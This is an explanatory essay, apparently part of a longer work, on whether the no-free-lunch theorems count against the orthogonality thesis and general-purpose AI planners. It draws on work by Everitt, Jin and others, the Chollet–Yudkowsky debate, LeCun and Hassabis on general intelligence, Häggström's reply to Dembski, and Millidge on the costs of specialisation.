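High complexity needn't make the search hard either. Suppose we start with the objective that counts matching choices, flip a coin for each of the billion plans, and add half a point to a plan's value if its coin lands heads. Writing down this objective takes over a billion bits. But correcting a choice adds a full point, and the coins can cancel at most half of that, so the searcher still finds the hidden plan in 31 tries.

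| Objective | Bits needed to describe it | Tries to find the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of matches with the hidden plan | 30 plus a short rule | 31 at most |
| 1 for the hidden plan, 0 for the rest | 30 plus a short rule | 537 million on average |
| Number of matches plus coin flips | over a billion | 31 at most |
| A coin flip for each plan, worth 1 or 0 | over a billion | 2 on average |

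The objective that counts matches is easy because it is separable, meaning each choice contributes to the value independently, so the searcher can work out the choices one by one. Smoothness and locality, the similarity between neighbours that hill climbing relies on, can help in a similar way. Streeter's condition for a tie between methods holds only if the searcher expects two candidates that share 98% of their make-up to be no closer in value than two that share 2%.

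Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity isn't enough to tell how hard an objective is to optimise, and say they are unsure what should replace it. They contrast this with prediction, where methods based on the universal distribution are, in a certain sense, theoretically optimal.

A defense of a general-purpose planner therefore can't rely on people's goals having short descriptions. "Log in to this account" is a short description, but a planner that could only try passwords and see whether they worked would face a needle objective. Making paperclips is easier because similar plans have similar results, so a search can use the results of one plan to find better ones. Many real goals have some of this structure, but a short description doesn't guarantee it. A planner can also avoid the problem if it can learn about the objective in another way, such as by reading its definition.

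## Does the theorem apply to an agent that knows its own goal?

The searcher in the no-free-lunch theorem does not know what it is looking for, but a paperclip maximiser does, because its engineers have written its goal into it. It can tell, without trying either, that a plan ending in ten million paperclips is better than one ending in none. It may not know which plans end in paperclips, but that is ignorance about steel and factories, not about its goal.

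### Separating the goal from the world

The objective that a planner searches over combines two functions. The world map w gives the outcome w(a) to which each action a leads, where an action can be a whole plan. The goal u gives the value u(o) of each outcome o. The value of an action is then

f(a) = u(w(a))

In a planner-plus-objective agent, u is the replaceable goal, and the world model is the agent's estimate of w.

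The theorem concerns f, the table of values for the agent's actions. It applies in full if every goal u is equally likely, w sends different actions to different outcomes, and the agent can learn about u only by acting and seeing the resulting value. With N actions, O outcomes and K possible values, a goal that produces a particular table must assign fixed values to the N outcomes that the actions reach, but it can assign any values to the other O − N. So K^(O − N) goals produce each table, and if all goals are equally likely, all tables are too. For example, with three actions, four outcomes and the values 0 and 1, there are 16 goals and eight tables. Two goals produce each table, and they differ only in the value of the outcome that no action reaches.

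This holds even if the agent knows w perfectly. A cook may know which soup every recipe makes and still not know which one the guest will like. Razied's objection is therefore correct about an agent that has to discover its goal by trial.

An agent that knows u can calculate f(a) for any action before taking it, if its world model is accurate. The theorem doesn't count computation between tries, so an agent with enough time to calculate can compare every action and take the best one on its first try, whatever its goal is.

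This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem defines a search method as a rule for choosing the next candidate from the values seen so far. A machine with a paperclip goal chooses differently from the same machine with a goal about digits of pi, so the two count as different search methods. In the earlier example of three guests who each like a different soup, every fixed choice of soup pleases one guest in three. A cook who knows which guest is at the table switches between the three choices and pleases everyone.

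The objection's conclusion that no planner can serve any final goal better than chance follows only for planners that have to discover their goal by trial.

Some of the planners in this debate don't start out knowing their goal. AIXI, for example, receives its reward from outside and has to learn what produces it.

### A lock with 20 switches

Suppose a lock has 20 up-or-down switches and opens for exactly one of their 2^20 = 1,048,576 settings. An agent that doesn't know the code and gets no feedback until the lock opens faces a needle objective. It needs about 524,000 tries on average, which takes about six days at one try per second. If the owner tells the agent the code, it needs one try.

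The planner is the same in both cases, and the only difference is a 20-bit message. If the owner reveals only the first ten switches, 1,024 settings remain, and the average falls to about 513 tries.

English proves that a search program can supply only about as much information about an objective as the program's own length. It can therefore excel at a patternless objective only if someone has built knowledge of that objective into it. In this example, installing the code makes the agent's program about 20 bits longer and removes the need for the 524,000 tries.

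An agent that can read the code can compare it with the switches one at a time, so it makes 20 easy decisions instead of one choice among a million.

Now suppose the owner states the code, but someone has rewired the lock so that each setting of the switches registers as a different code, in no particular order. The agent knows which code it wants the lock to register but not which setting produces it. Each failure rules out only one setting, so the agent again needs about 524,000 tries on average.

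| Does the agent know the code? | Does the agent know the wiring? | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | Yes | about 524,000 |
| Yes | No | about 524,000 |
| No | No | about 524,000 |

Many ordinary requests resemble the third row. "Open the safe" is a clear goal, but the agent lacks a fact about the safe. In the earlier example of logging in to an account, it lacks the password. An agent that knows its goal can still lack facts about its environment, and this can hinder it as much as not knowing the goal.

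If the rewired lock displays the code each setting registers as, the failed tries are still useful. An agent that has written down all 1,048,576 results can immediately open the lock for any code the owner later chooses. A later part of this section describes research on a much more general version of this strategy.

### Which goals can an agent hold?

Streeter's point about the objectives that computers evaluate also applies to goals. An agent can only use a goal that it can store, and this excludes nearly all the goals the theorem averages over. Suppose describing an outcome takes 100 yes-or-no facts, so that there are 2^100 possible outcomes, or about 10^30. A goal that approves or disapproves of each outcome with no pattern needs a table with one bit per outcome, which would fill about 160 quadrillion one-terabyte drives.

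A better encoding would not help, because a typical table is nearly incompressible. English gives the example of functions that assign a 32-bit number to every 32-bit number. Each table takes 2^37 bits, about 17 gigabytes, and fewer than one in 2^134,217,728 of them can be compressed by even a tenth of a percent. The same counting applies to outcomes described by 100 bits, so nobody could physically represent a typical goal over them.

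An agent with a terabyte of memory for its goal can store only extremely compressible goals, whose descriptions are at least 10^17 times shorter than their tables.

This weakens Razied's reply that no physical law limits how values can be assigned to arrangements of the world. The reply is true of mathematical functions, but an agent has to store its goal, and physics limits how much it can store. Razied's own example is a goal that specifies a location for every atom in the universe. Unless the desired arrangement had a pattern, an agent with that goal would have to store a separate entry for every atom, including its own.

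The storage argument has two limits. First, an agent can hold a short goal that refers to something patternless. "Please this guest" is only a few words, but the guest might score every soup by rolling a die. How the guest will react is a fact about the world, so the patternless part is in the world map, and the agent does no better than chance at finding good soups. Second, a goal short enough to store may still be hard to achieve, as with needle objectives.

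Still, anyone who uses the theorem to argue that some agent with a goal would fail needs to show that the failure also occurs among the tiny fraction of goals that fit into an agent.

### Stated goals that are hard to work out

Wolpert and Macready anticipated part of the reply that an agent knows its own goal. They point out that many aspects of a fully specified objective are still "effectively unknown", such as where its best value lies. They think it is often most appropriate to represent this ignorance as a probability distribution over objectives, as if the searcher did not know which one it faced. They also note that people usually act this way in practice, because they use the same algorithm on every problem in a class and ignore the differences between them.

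The theorem applies to a planner that has its goal but can't see inside it. Suppose a lock's owner gives the planner, instead of the code, a sealed program that outputs "yes" for the right code and "no" for all others. The program completely specifies the goal, but the planner can only test codes on it one at a time, so it is doing black-box search internally.

An agent can search much faster in its head than by trying codes on the real lock. A computer that runs the sealed program a billion times per second finds the code in about half a millisecond on average, then opens the lock on the first real try. But the search time grows quickly with the number of switches. With 100 switches instead of 20, the same computer would need about 20 trillion years.

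A planner can do better when it can read how its goal is defined, as with the plainly stated code, but reading the definition doesn't always make the answer easy to find. Suppose the goal is to set 300 switches to satisfy a long list of rules, each about three switches, such as "switch 4 is up, or switch 9 is down, or switch 17 is up". The agent knows every rule, controls every switch, and can quickly check any setting against the list. But finding a setting that satisfies all the rules is an NP-hard problem, which means that a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although nobody has proved it.

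Reading the rules still helps. Each rule excludes one of the eight possible settings of its three switches. If 100 of the rules have no switches in common, the agent can use them to reduce the number of candidates from 8^100 to 7^100, a factor of about 630,000. More than 10^84 candidates would remain.

Computational hardness is a different kind of obstacle from the one in the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert and Macready call their analysis complementary to computational complexity theory, because complexity theory mostly concerns the resources needed in the worst case and largely ignores the statistics of search, which are all they analyze. An NP-hard problem can have many easy cases, and on the hard ones a planner may be far better than random search and still too slow to finish.

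Computational hardness is still a better argument than the no-free-lunch theorems against a planner that achieves every goal, because it applies even when the planner knows its goal, and it doesn't assume that all objectives are equally likely. If the common belief is right, no planner can quickly find a perfect solution for every goal that people can state in a few pages. This doesn't affect the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because its tractability proviso already allows for goals that are hard for every agent.

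### Exploring first and hearing the goal later

The strategy of writing down what every setting of the lock does also works when actions have uncertain results and an agent has to take many steps. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied agents that explore an environment before anyone gives them a goal or any reward. Somebody then names a reward function, and the agent has to produce a good plan from its records alone.

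Their result rests on the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number S of states, and the agent has A possible actions in each.
- The agent acts in episodes of H steps, and can begin as many new episodes as it needs.
- The chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current state, the action and the number of the step.
- The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1.

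A plan counts as good if its average total reward is within ε of the best possible. Jin and colleagues prove that about

H^5 × S² × A / ε²

episodes of exploration are enough, leaving out a constant, logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. With high probability, the agent can then find a good plan for any reward function that anyone names, including one designed by an adversary, and for as many of them as they like.

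The agent begins by giving itself temporary goals, using an existing learning algorithm to practise reaching each state at each step. It then mixes the behaviours it has practised so that it visits every reachable state reasonably often. From the records of these visits, it estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. When it is given the real reward, it plans backwards from the last step, choosing the action with the highest expected total reward at each point.

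Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't gather enough data about them. The proof shows that it can ignore a state at a given step if no behaviour reaches it then with a probability above ε / (2SH²). There are at most S × H combinations of state and step, and an episode's total reward is at most H, so ignoring all the hard-to-reach ones lowers the expected reward by at most ε/2. This calculation depends on the limit on rewards. If a goal gave a billion points to an outcome with a one in a million chance, the agent could no longer safely ignore it.

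In 2021, Ménard and colleagues cut the number of exploration episodes needed by reducing the H⁵ factor to H³. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, when the chances of moving between states can differ from step to step. Learning a good plan for a single known reward takes about S × A × H³ / ε² episodes, so preparing for every possible reward takes S times as many.

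The factor of S arises because an agent that knows its goal needs to learn only how good each action's results are on average, which is one number for each action in each state. An agent that doesn't know its goal has to learn how likely each of the S possible next states is, because its goal might depend on any of them.

If a goal consists of approving or disapproving of each state, an environment with 100 states has 2^100 possible goals, or about 10^30. A hundred times as much exploration therefore prepares the agent for all of them.

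If the goals come from a shorter list, the cost is lower. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent that knows M reward functions in advance can learn a good plan for each of them in about

S × A × H³ × log M / ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 goals, log M is about 4.6, whereas learning each one separately would multiply the cost by 100. Part of the saving remains available even if the agent doesn't see the list while it explores. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches the same main term in this case, and its exploration method also works when the reward can be anything at all, with S times as many episodes.

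Chen and Zhang's lower bound grows with the smaller of log M and S, so adding goals eventually stops raising the bound. The two results are consistent because the logarithm of the number of yes-or-no goals over S states is proportional to S.

These guarantees hold for every environment of the given size, without assuming that some environments are more likely than others. They are compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem partly because the agent is told its goal and partly because the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state, the action and the step. With four actions and 20 steps, there are about 10^12 possible sequences of actions, but the agent doesn't have to try them all. If there are 100 states, it can learn what each action does in each state at each step, which is 8,000 combinations, and calculate where a sequence will lead. This shortcut would fail if every map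 from sequences to outcomes were possible, because the agent would learn nothing about the other sequences from trying one.

The results also apply to agents that can't read their goals. Jin and colleagues point out that an agent that explores every significant state often enough to plan has also explored enough to learn the rewards there. In a small environment, an agent can therefore learn to pursue even a hidden, patternless goal over states, just as a cook who has served a guest all 1,000 soups knows the guest's favourite.

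### Worlds too large to explore

Most real environments have more than 100 states. If it takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe a state, S² is about 10^60, and no agent could complete that many episodes. The agent has to predict the results of actions it has never tried, so the no-free-lunch theorem for learning applies again.

English proves that version along with the one for search. It applies to a world map if the cases are actions and the labels are outcomes. If every world map is equally likely, an agent that has seen the outcomes of a thousand actions knows nothing about the outcome of an action it hasn't tried.

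Knowing its goal doesn't help the agent choose which action to try in such a world. If it approves of one outcome in 50, each untried action has a 2% chance of success whatever has happened so far, so all search methods perform equally well. Knowing its goal does have a smaller benefit, because the agent can recognise a perfect outcome and stop. A cook who doesn't know the highest possible score might keep trying recipes after finding the best soup.

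*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* argues that the theorem has almost nothing to do with AGI, because making and carrying out plans in the real world is very different from working out an unknown function that someone generated with dice. The post is right about the goal, which a planner already knows. But a planner still has to learn how the world responds to its actions, and that is an unknown function. The post's argument holds for this function too, because it doesn't look random. The compression experiments of Goldblum and colleagues are some evidence for this, since shuffling real data made it much harder to compress.

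Some results show how much structure a large environment needs for an agent to explore first and learn its goal later. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies linear environments, where the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of d known features of the current state and action. In these environments, an agent can explore without a goal in about d² × H^5 / ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode and ε is the allowed shortfall from the best policy. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. The paper also proves that even an agent that knows its reward from the start needs a number of episodes proportional to d², so not knowing the goal while exploring doesn't worsen how the required number of episodes grows with d.

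*Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) reports a proof that a weaker kind of structure isn't enough. If only the value of acting optimally is a weighted sum of features, and the chances of moving between states need not be, an agent exploring without a goal may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of steps per episode, H. An agent can learn the first kind of structure before it has a goal because that structure is in the chances of moving between states. The weaker kind describes the best way to pursue a particular goal, so it may leave nothing regular for the agent to learn beforehand.

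## Would the same argument rule out human intelligence?

People achieve many of their goals, such as building bridges and walking on the Moon, in a world far too large to explore. Arbital answers the objection by pointing out that human intelligence works in the real world, so no theorem of this kind can prohibit an intelligence from working "at least that well". Anyone who uses the no-free-lunch theorem to rule out machine intelligence in general must be proving too much, because the same reasoning would apply to a human brain considered as a physical system. Since that reasoning would lead to a conclusion everyone knows to be false, at least one of its steps must be wrong, even if nobody has yet found which.

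### What human ability refutes

The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to people. If a guest scored each dish by rolling a die, a master chef would do no better on average than someone choosing dishes at random.

Human ability is consistent with the objection's literal conclusion that no planner beats random choice on every final goal, since no person does either. But it refutes the further step from "cannot beat chance on every goal" to "cannot be a capable agent with a wide choice of goals". Razied claimed that a superintelligence does no better than a generator of random actions when averaged over every goal. The same is true of a civil engineer, but that is no reason to doubt that her bridges will stand.

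The theorem applies to whatever carries out the search, so human minds would not be exempt even if they were immaterial. Someone who thinks that minds are not physical might reject Arbital's comparison between brains and machines, but an immaterial mind that had to learn the guest's marks by serving soup would still tie with random search.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 Chollet published an essay arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that we know this from the no-free-lunch theorem, because "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that humans are specialised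 in the problem of being human, just as octopuses are in the problem of being octopuses.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the no-free-lunch theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". People sometimes cite Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that AGI is impossible. Yudkowsky says the standard reply is "Why doesn't your argument rule out humans?", and he asks Chollet a version of the same question.

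He also offers an account of what people have that an octopus lacks, if it isn't the ability to beat chance on everything. His example is predicting coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula for guessing the next flip of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives the next flip a five in six chance of heads. Someone who thinks every sequence of flips is equally likely would still say one in two.

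One can compare predictors by how many bits they need to record what happened. An outcome takes fewer bits if the predictor gave it a higher probability. The table gives the average number of bits for 1,000 flips, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Fair coin | 73% heads | 7% heads | Strict alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% heads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always says 73% heads | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 |
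| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 371 | 1,005 |

The predictor that always predicts 73% does very well on one coin and badly on the others. Laplace's rule nearly matches it on that coin and also does well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, without being given the bias in advance. A fair coin produces every sequence equally often, so the first column is the average over all sequences. On that average, Laplace's rule loses to even odds, as it must, by four bits in a thousand.

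Laplace's rule treats a strictly alternating sequence like flips of a fair coin, whereas a person would soon see the pattern. People are therefore more general predictors than Laplace's rule, in the sense that they do well in more of the environments that the real world tends to produce. Yudkowsky ranks people below an ideal predictor that is based on the universal distribution and that no computer could run. None of these predictors beats chance on every sequence, but some are still more general than others.

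Yudkowsky therefore replies that people solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, which is why people can walk on the Moon. People are still not absolutely general, because the Moon has a lot in common with the Earth. He grants that human thinking would stop working in a universe where each measurement of an electron's charge was unrelated to the one before.

### Are people specialists who only seem general?

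The best counter-reply accepts that people are competent but denies that their intelligence is general. Part of Chollet's evidence was that a newly made human brain placed in an octopus would probably not survive more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes in a moving head. Yudkowsky concedes that the part of the brain that controls movement may be that narrow. But he expects that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, much as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which they did not evolve to do.

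Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, put the counter-reply more forcefully on a podcast in December 2025. He said that human generality is "simply an illusion", because the problems people can grasp are "the ones that we can think of" and there are many others that nobody can imagine (quoted in Sullivan 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*).

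This point is serious because it explains why people would think their intelligence was general whether or not it was. Suppose a cook knows 50 of 1,000 recipes, has never heard of the rest, and grades himself on the dishes he knows. He will always get full marks. Similarly, people compile the list of human achievements from goals that have occurred to them.

The point limits what the list can prove, but the achievements on it are still real. People can also see some of their own blind spots, including LeCun's main example, chess. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying "Chess. We suck," which he attributes to human memory being too small to search the tree of possible moves.

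Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He did not dispute the no-free-lunch theorem, and The Decoder reports him as saying that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the kinds of problem it is learning. But he argued that such a system could in principle learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines", or roughly, general-purpose computers with limited memory. He also thought it more telling that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

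Hassabis's claim is compatible with the theorem, but it cannot answer the objection by itself. Random search also finds every solution given enough time, and a system that can run any program may still need many tries to find a good one. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a similar reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote. They argue that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

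LeCun is right that a brain, like any other agent, can store only a minute fraction of all possible functions. But Hassabis had already allowed for limits of this kind. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the range of problems people can handle deserves the word "general".

### What a specialist can do

The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on whether human intelligence is called general. If people are specialists, then a specialist can design a bridge one month and a dam the next, or prosecute one defendant and defend another. A machine specialised in the same way could plan a paperclip factory, calculate digits of pi or count grains of sand, because people can make progress on all of these. It would be a capable agent, and its operator could change its goal.

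The argument that the theorem makes AGI impossible uses "general" in two senses. If the word means "beats chance on every objective", the theorem shows that nothing is general, but nobody needs a machine to be. If it means "handles as wide a range of goals as a person does", the theorem doesn't rule it out, because people already do it. Chollet could avoid the ambiguity by saying that AI will be specialised in the way people are, but then he can't use the theorem to argue against a machine that is better than people at the things people do.

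LeCun's own views show that the orthogonality thesis depends little on general intelligence. In the same podcast, he took a position close to the thesis when he rejected the fear that a very intelligent AI would take over, arguing that being intelligent and wanting to dominate "are two different things".

The human example has a weakness unrelated to the theorem. The goals that people swap so easily are mostly means to other ends. The engineer designs the dam for a salary, for the respect of colleagues or because she enjoys the work, and these motives stay much the same when the commission changes. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and human final goals vary far less than human jobs. Human ability is therefore good evidence that one planner can serve many goals, but weaker evidence that a planner could keep its skill whatever its final goals were. Getting from the first claim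 to the second requires a further argument, such as Arbital's thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips.

### At least as well as people

Arbital's phrase "at least that well" accurately describes how much the reply establishes. Human ability shows that a machine could do what people do, with the sort of goals that people have. No person has ever tried to put every atom in the universe in a specified place, so the reply doesn't show whether any agent could pursue the goal in Razied's example well.

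The example of human intelligence also doesn't show that anything could be much better than people. Yudkowsky tries to extend it by asking why the no-free-lunch argument wouldn't also have ruled out humans who far outperform chimpanzees. The theorem was just as true before humans existed, so a chimpanzee able to follow the proof could have cited it to argue that no animal would ever be much cleverer than a chimpanzee, and would have been wrong. The theorem therefore sets no ceiling at the level of chimpanzees, and a critic who thinks it sets one at the human level has to explain what is different about that level.

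This removes one reason for believing in a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the no-free-lunch theorems "uninteresting" because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in every environment, but it also asks whether some more restrictive theorem might be true. Generalising may simply be very hard. The essay notes that institutions, and people with computers, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but still have blind spots. Human ability can't settle this question, because a barrier slightly above the human level would have left human history unchanged.

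Yudkowsky's evidence against such a barrier was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything human players had learned about the game. It shows that the best human performance on a task need not be close to the best possible. But AlphaGo Zero played only Go, so it is not evidence that one program could surpass humans across many tasks.

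Even so, the lower bound on what the theorem permits is higher than one person's ability. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but not with its title, argued in a 2017 blog post that simulating a population of average humans, with more people and at greater speed, would speed up scientific discovery. He didn't expect progress to come that way, and thought it more likely to come from people using better tools to build better tools. But if the theorem permits one person, it also permits a million faster ones, each just as specialised.

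### The same argument against evolution

The no-free-lunch theorem has been used before to argue against something that appears to work. William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that complex living things show signs of having an intelligent maker. In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, he used the theorem against the theory of evolution by natural selection. Evolution is in some ways a better test of this form of argument than AI, because biologists know a great deal about the objective involved.

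Häggström's *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005) presents Dembski's argument as a search problem. The candidates are all DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, about three billion pairs of letters, which gives about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion sequences. The objective is fitness, and the target is any sequence that would produce a creature with what Dembski calls specified complexity. Häggström finds this notion hard to pin down, but it certainly covers large animals. Random search would need at least about 10^1000 tries to find such a sequence, far more than the Earth's age allows. Since no search method beats random search on average, Dembski concluded that natural selection could not have found one either.

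He also argued that if real fitness isn't random, an intelligent designer must have arranged it to suit the search.

Wolpert reviewed Dembski's book, and the forum thread *Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002) preserves the text. His main complaint was vagueness. He compared the book to other philosophical writing that nobody has made mathematically precise, and said it was "written in jello", so that one couldn't even call the argument right or wrong. Dembski never properly specified the quantities that the theorems depend on. But Wolpert took the question seriously. He wrote that if Dembski had shown that some biological search did better than all but a fraction of 10^−50 of the alternatives, there would be a major mystery to explain.

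Wolpert added that the theorems Dembski used concern a fixed objective, whereas species evolve together, and each one's changes alter the fitness of the others. Wolpert cited then-recent results indicating that search methods do not all perform equally well on average in such cases.

Häggström thinks this reply misses the main fault in Dembski's argument, which is its assumption of a uniform prior. One can construct a no-free-lunch theorem for species that evolve together by making fitness depend on which other sequences are in use and weighting all such fitness functions equally. Wolpert and Macready had already covered objectives that change over time. Neither version would have improved Dembski's argument, because the argument would still have assumed a uniform prior.

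Replying that evolution is more complicated than the theorem allows can seem to concede that the theorem applies in the simple case. *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (2011), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary theory, describes an example. Eric Holloway, writing on a site that supports intelligent design, used the replies by Wolpert and the biologist Allen Orr as evidence that Dembski's critics accept that the theorem applies to evolution.

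Häggström instead attacks the uniform prior. If it held for fitness, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a whole genome at random, which would almost certainly produce no creature at all. Given how often human DNA mutates, he writes, "we would all be dead". In reality, similar sequences usually have similar fitness. He does not claim that this alone guarantees that natural selection will succeed, but anyone who wants to show that it would fail has to study realistic fitness functions.

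He also doesn't think that this similarity requires a designer. Similar causes often have similar effects. For example, most single-letter mutations in people have no detectable effect on fitness, which biologists explain by noting that most human DNA doesn't code for anything.

In the same forum thread, a participant quotes Dembski as saying that the theorems were only one instance of his real point, which he called displacement. On this view, an evolutionary explanation never accounts for complexity but only moves it elsewhere, for instance into the fitness function. This is partly right, because a search method that beats chance must suit its objectives, and one can always ask how it came to suit them. For natural selection, part of the answer is the chemistry that makes similar genomes build similar bodies, and for human beings it is evolution followed by a lifetime of learning.

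Even Dembski's answer would not undermine the orthogonality thesis for AI. He held that a search succeeds only if an intelligent designer fits it to its problem, and an AI's engineers could do that.

The cases also differ in a way that favours the critics of the thesis. Dembski thought a designer had made animals, so pointing to their existence would not have persuaded him, and Häggström had to find the faulty assumption in Dembski's argument. Häggström could do so because a genome's fitness depends on nature, which is regular. An agent's final goal doesn't have to be regular, so his reply doesn't carry over to patternless goals.

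## What does it cost to be good at many goals?

An agent that serves many goals may be possible but need far more resources than an agent that serves one. This is the strongest form of the objection to the orthogonality thesis, because it doesn't depend on goals nobody has. If the difference in resources is large enough, engineers will build specialized agents, and general-purpose planners will remain hypothetical.

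### Paying for a goal that can change

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge points out that engineers often avoid building an agent as a planner plus an objective, because a planner that consults its world model before every decision needs a great deal of computation. Engineers who train agents by reward often produce a policy instead, which is a function that goes straight from a situation to an action. Millidge describes this as amortising the planning. The agent does the planning computation during training and uses the result in all its later decisions.

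Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans of 50 steps each, so it runs its world model 50,000 times per decision. A trained policy makes the same decision with one calculation about as large as a single run of the world model. If training took a billion such calculations, the policy uses less total computation than the planner after about 20,000 decisions. But a policy trained to make paperclips may be very bad at computing digits of pi, and training a new one takes another billion calculations. The planner needs only the new objective. So the planner uses less computation if its owner changes the goal more often than every 20,000 decisions, and otherwise the policy does.

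Specialisation can also affect what an agent knows. An agent trained from start to finish on a single reward learns only the facts that matter for that reward. If the colour of steel wire makes no difference to the number of paperclips, the agent may never learn to tell red wire from blue, and it can't recover this information when somebody asks for red things. An agent that is ready for any goal has to keep facts that are useless for its present goal but might matter for another.

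Millidge concludes that full flexibility is one end of a trade-off, with different designs at different points along it. A gentle trade-off would favour a few very general systems, while a steep one would favour many "hyper-specialized" ones. He doesn't estimate how steep the trade-off is.

Readers objected more to the title of *Orthogonality is expensive* than to its argument. The LessWrong version distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning engineers could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning one AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Millidge's argument is only about orthogonality at runtime. He first put this distinction in a footnote, and a commenter who had always considered the design version the core of the thesis said the post was very confusing without it. Millidge agreed that he needed a better name and suggested "well factoredness".

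Another commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* pointed out that the thesis requires only that intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, but agreed that being good at many goals takes more resources. In the commenter's example, two superhuman agents with equal computing power have different goals, so one would learn more about metallurgy and the other more about prime numbers. Swapping their goals would make both less effective, at least for a while.

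### Does the theorem set a price?

Millidge calls the trade-off a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem supports much less than that. It implies that better results on some objectives come with worse results on others, which can all be patternless ones that nobody will ever need to pursue. It doesn't imply that being good at many goals takes more memory, computing time or money. The theorem also ignores computation between tries, so it doesn't measure the saving that Millidge describes.

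Specialists have an advantage for a simpler reason. The best method for a single goal must do at least as well at it as the best method for 1,000 goals, because the second method could also be used for the single goal. This doesn't depend on any no-free-lunch theorem. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a LessWrong post, suggests that people who cite the theorem against general AI usually have this fact in mind. The post grants that, with the same resources, one could probably build something better than a general algorithm at any particular problem, but adds that this is true however small the improvement is.

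Specializing sometimes brings no improvement. Among the salt guests, one accepts only the saltiest soup, one accepts the two saltiest, and one accepts all three. A cook who starts with the saltiest soup pleases each of them on the first try, so no specialist could do better. The theorem also holds for the three guests who each like a different soup, but there a specialist does three times as well as a cook who can't tell the guests apart.

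The post also argues that more resources can close any gap between a general system and specialists, because engineers can combine the specialists into one large system and because specialists run into diminishing returns. For example, no program can do arithmetic with better than 100% accuracy. A commenter replied that a chess program can store a table of good opening moves, which gives it a large advantage over a general game-player with the same computing power. But somebody had to work out the table, so a general program could read the rules of chess, do the same preparation, and then play equally well. No program can hold such tables for every possible game, since there are infinitely many. A general program therefore needs either storage for tables prepared in advance or time to prepare them on demand, and how much depends on the games.

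### Finite energy and many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, given finite energy, a system that spends it on a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero. They present this as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument, because the theorem doesn't involve energy and the energy argument assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others.

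A system can often be good at many goals without dividing its resources among them. A pocket calculator can multiply any two numbers of up to eight digits, which gives about 10^16 different tasks. Its designers didn't have to work on each task separately, because one method of multiplication handles them all. How thinly a general system has to spread its resources depends on how much its tasks have in common.

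Goldfeder and colleagues recognise this in machine learning. Training one network on several tasks can help if the tasks share an underlying structure. If the tasks compete for the same capacity, performance suffers, an effect called negative transfer. Some large models deal with this by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. The paper takes such routing as evidence that specialisation wins. But routing also lets specialists share one system, so a user who needs several skills need not notice any difference.

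Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein shapes through training and a design specific to that problem. They say an AI tasked with folding both proteins and laundry is highly unlikely to beat a specialist at either, though it might match the protein specialist if it developed specialised internal parts. Computational hardness is a separate obstacle. They note that classical planning problems are intractable in the worst case, and that an agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting the environments and goals it handles.

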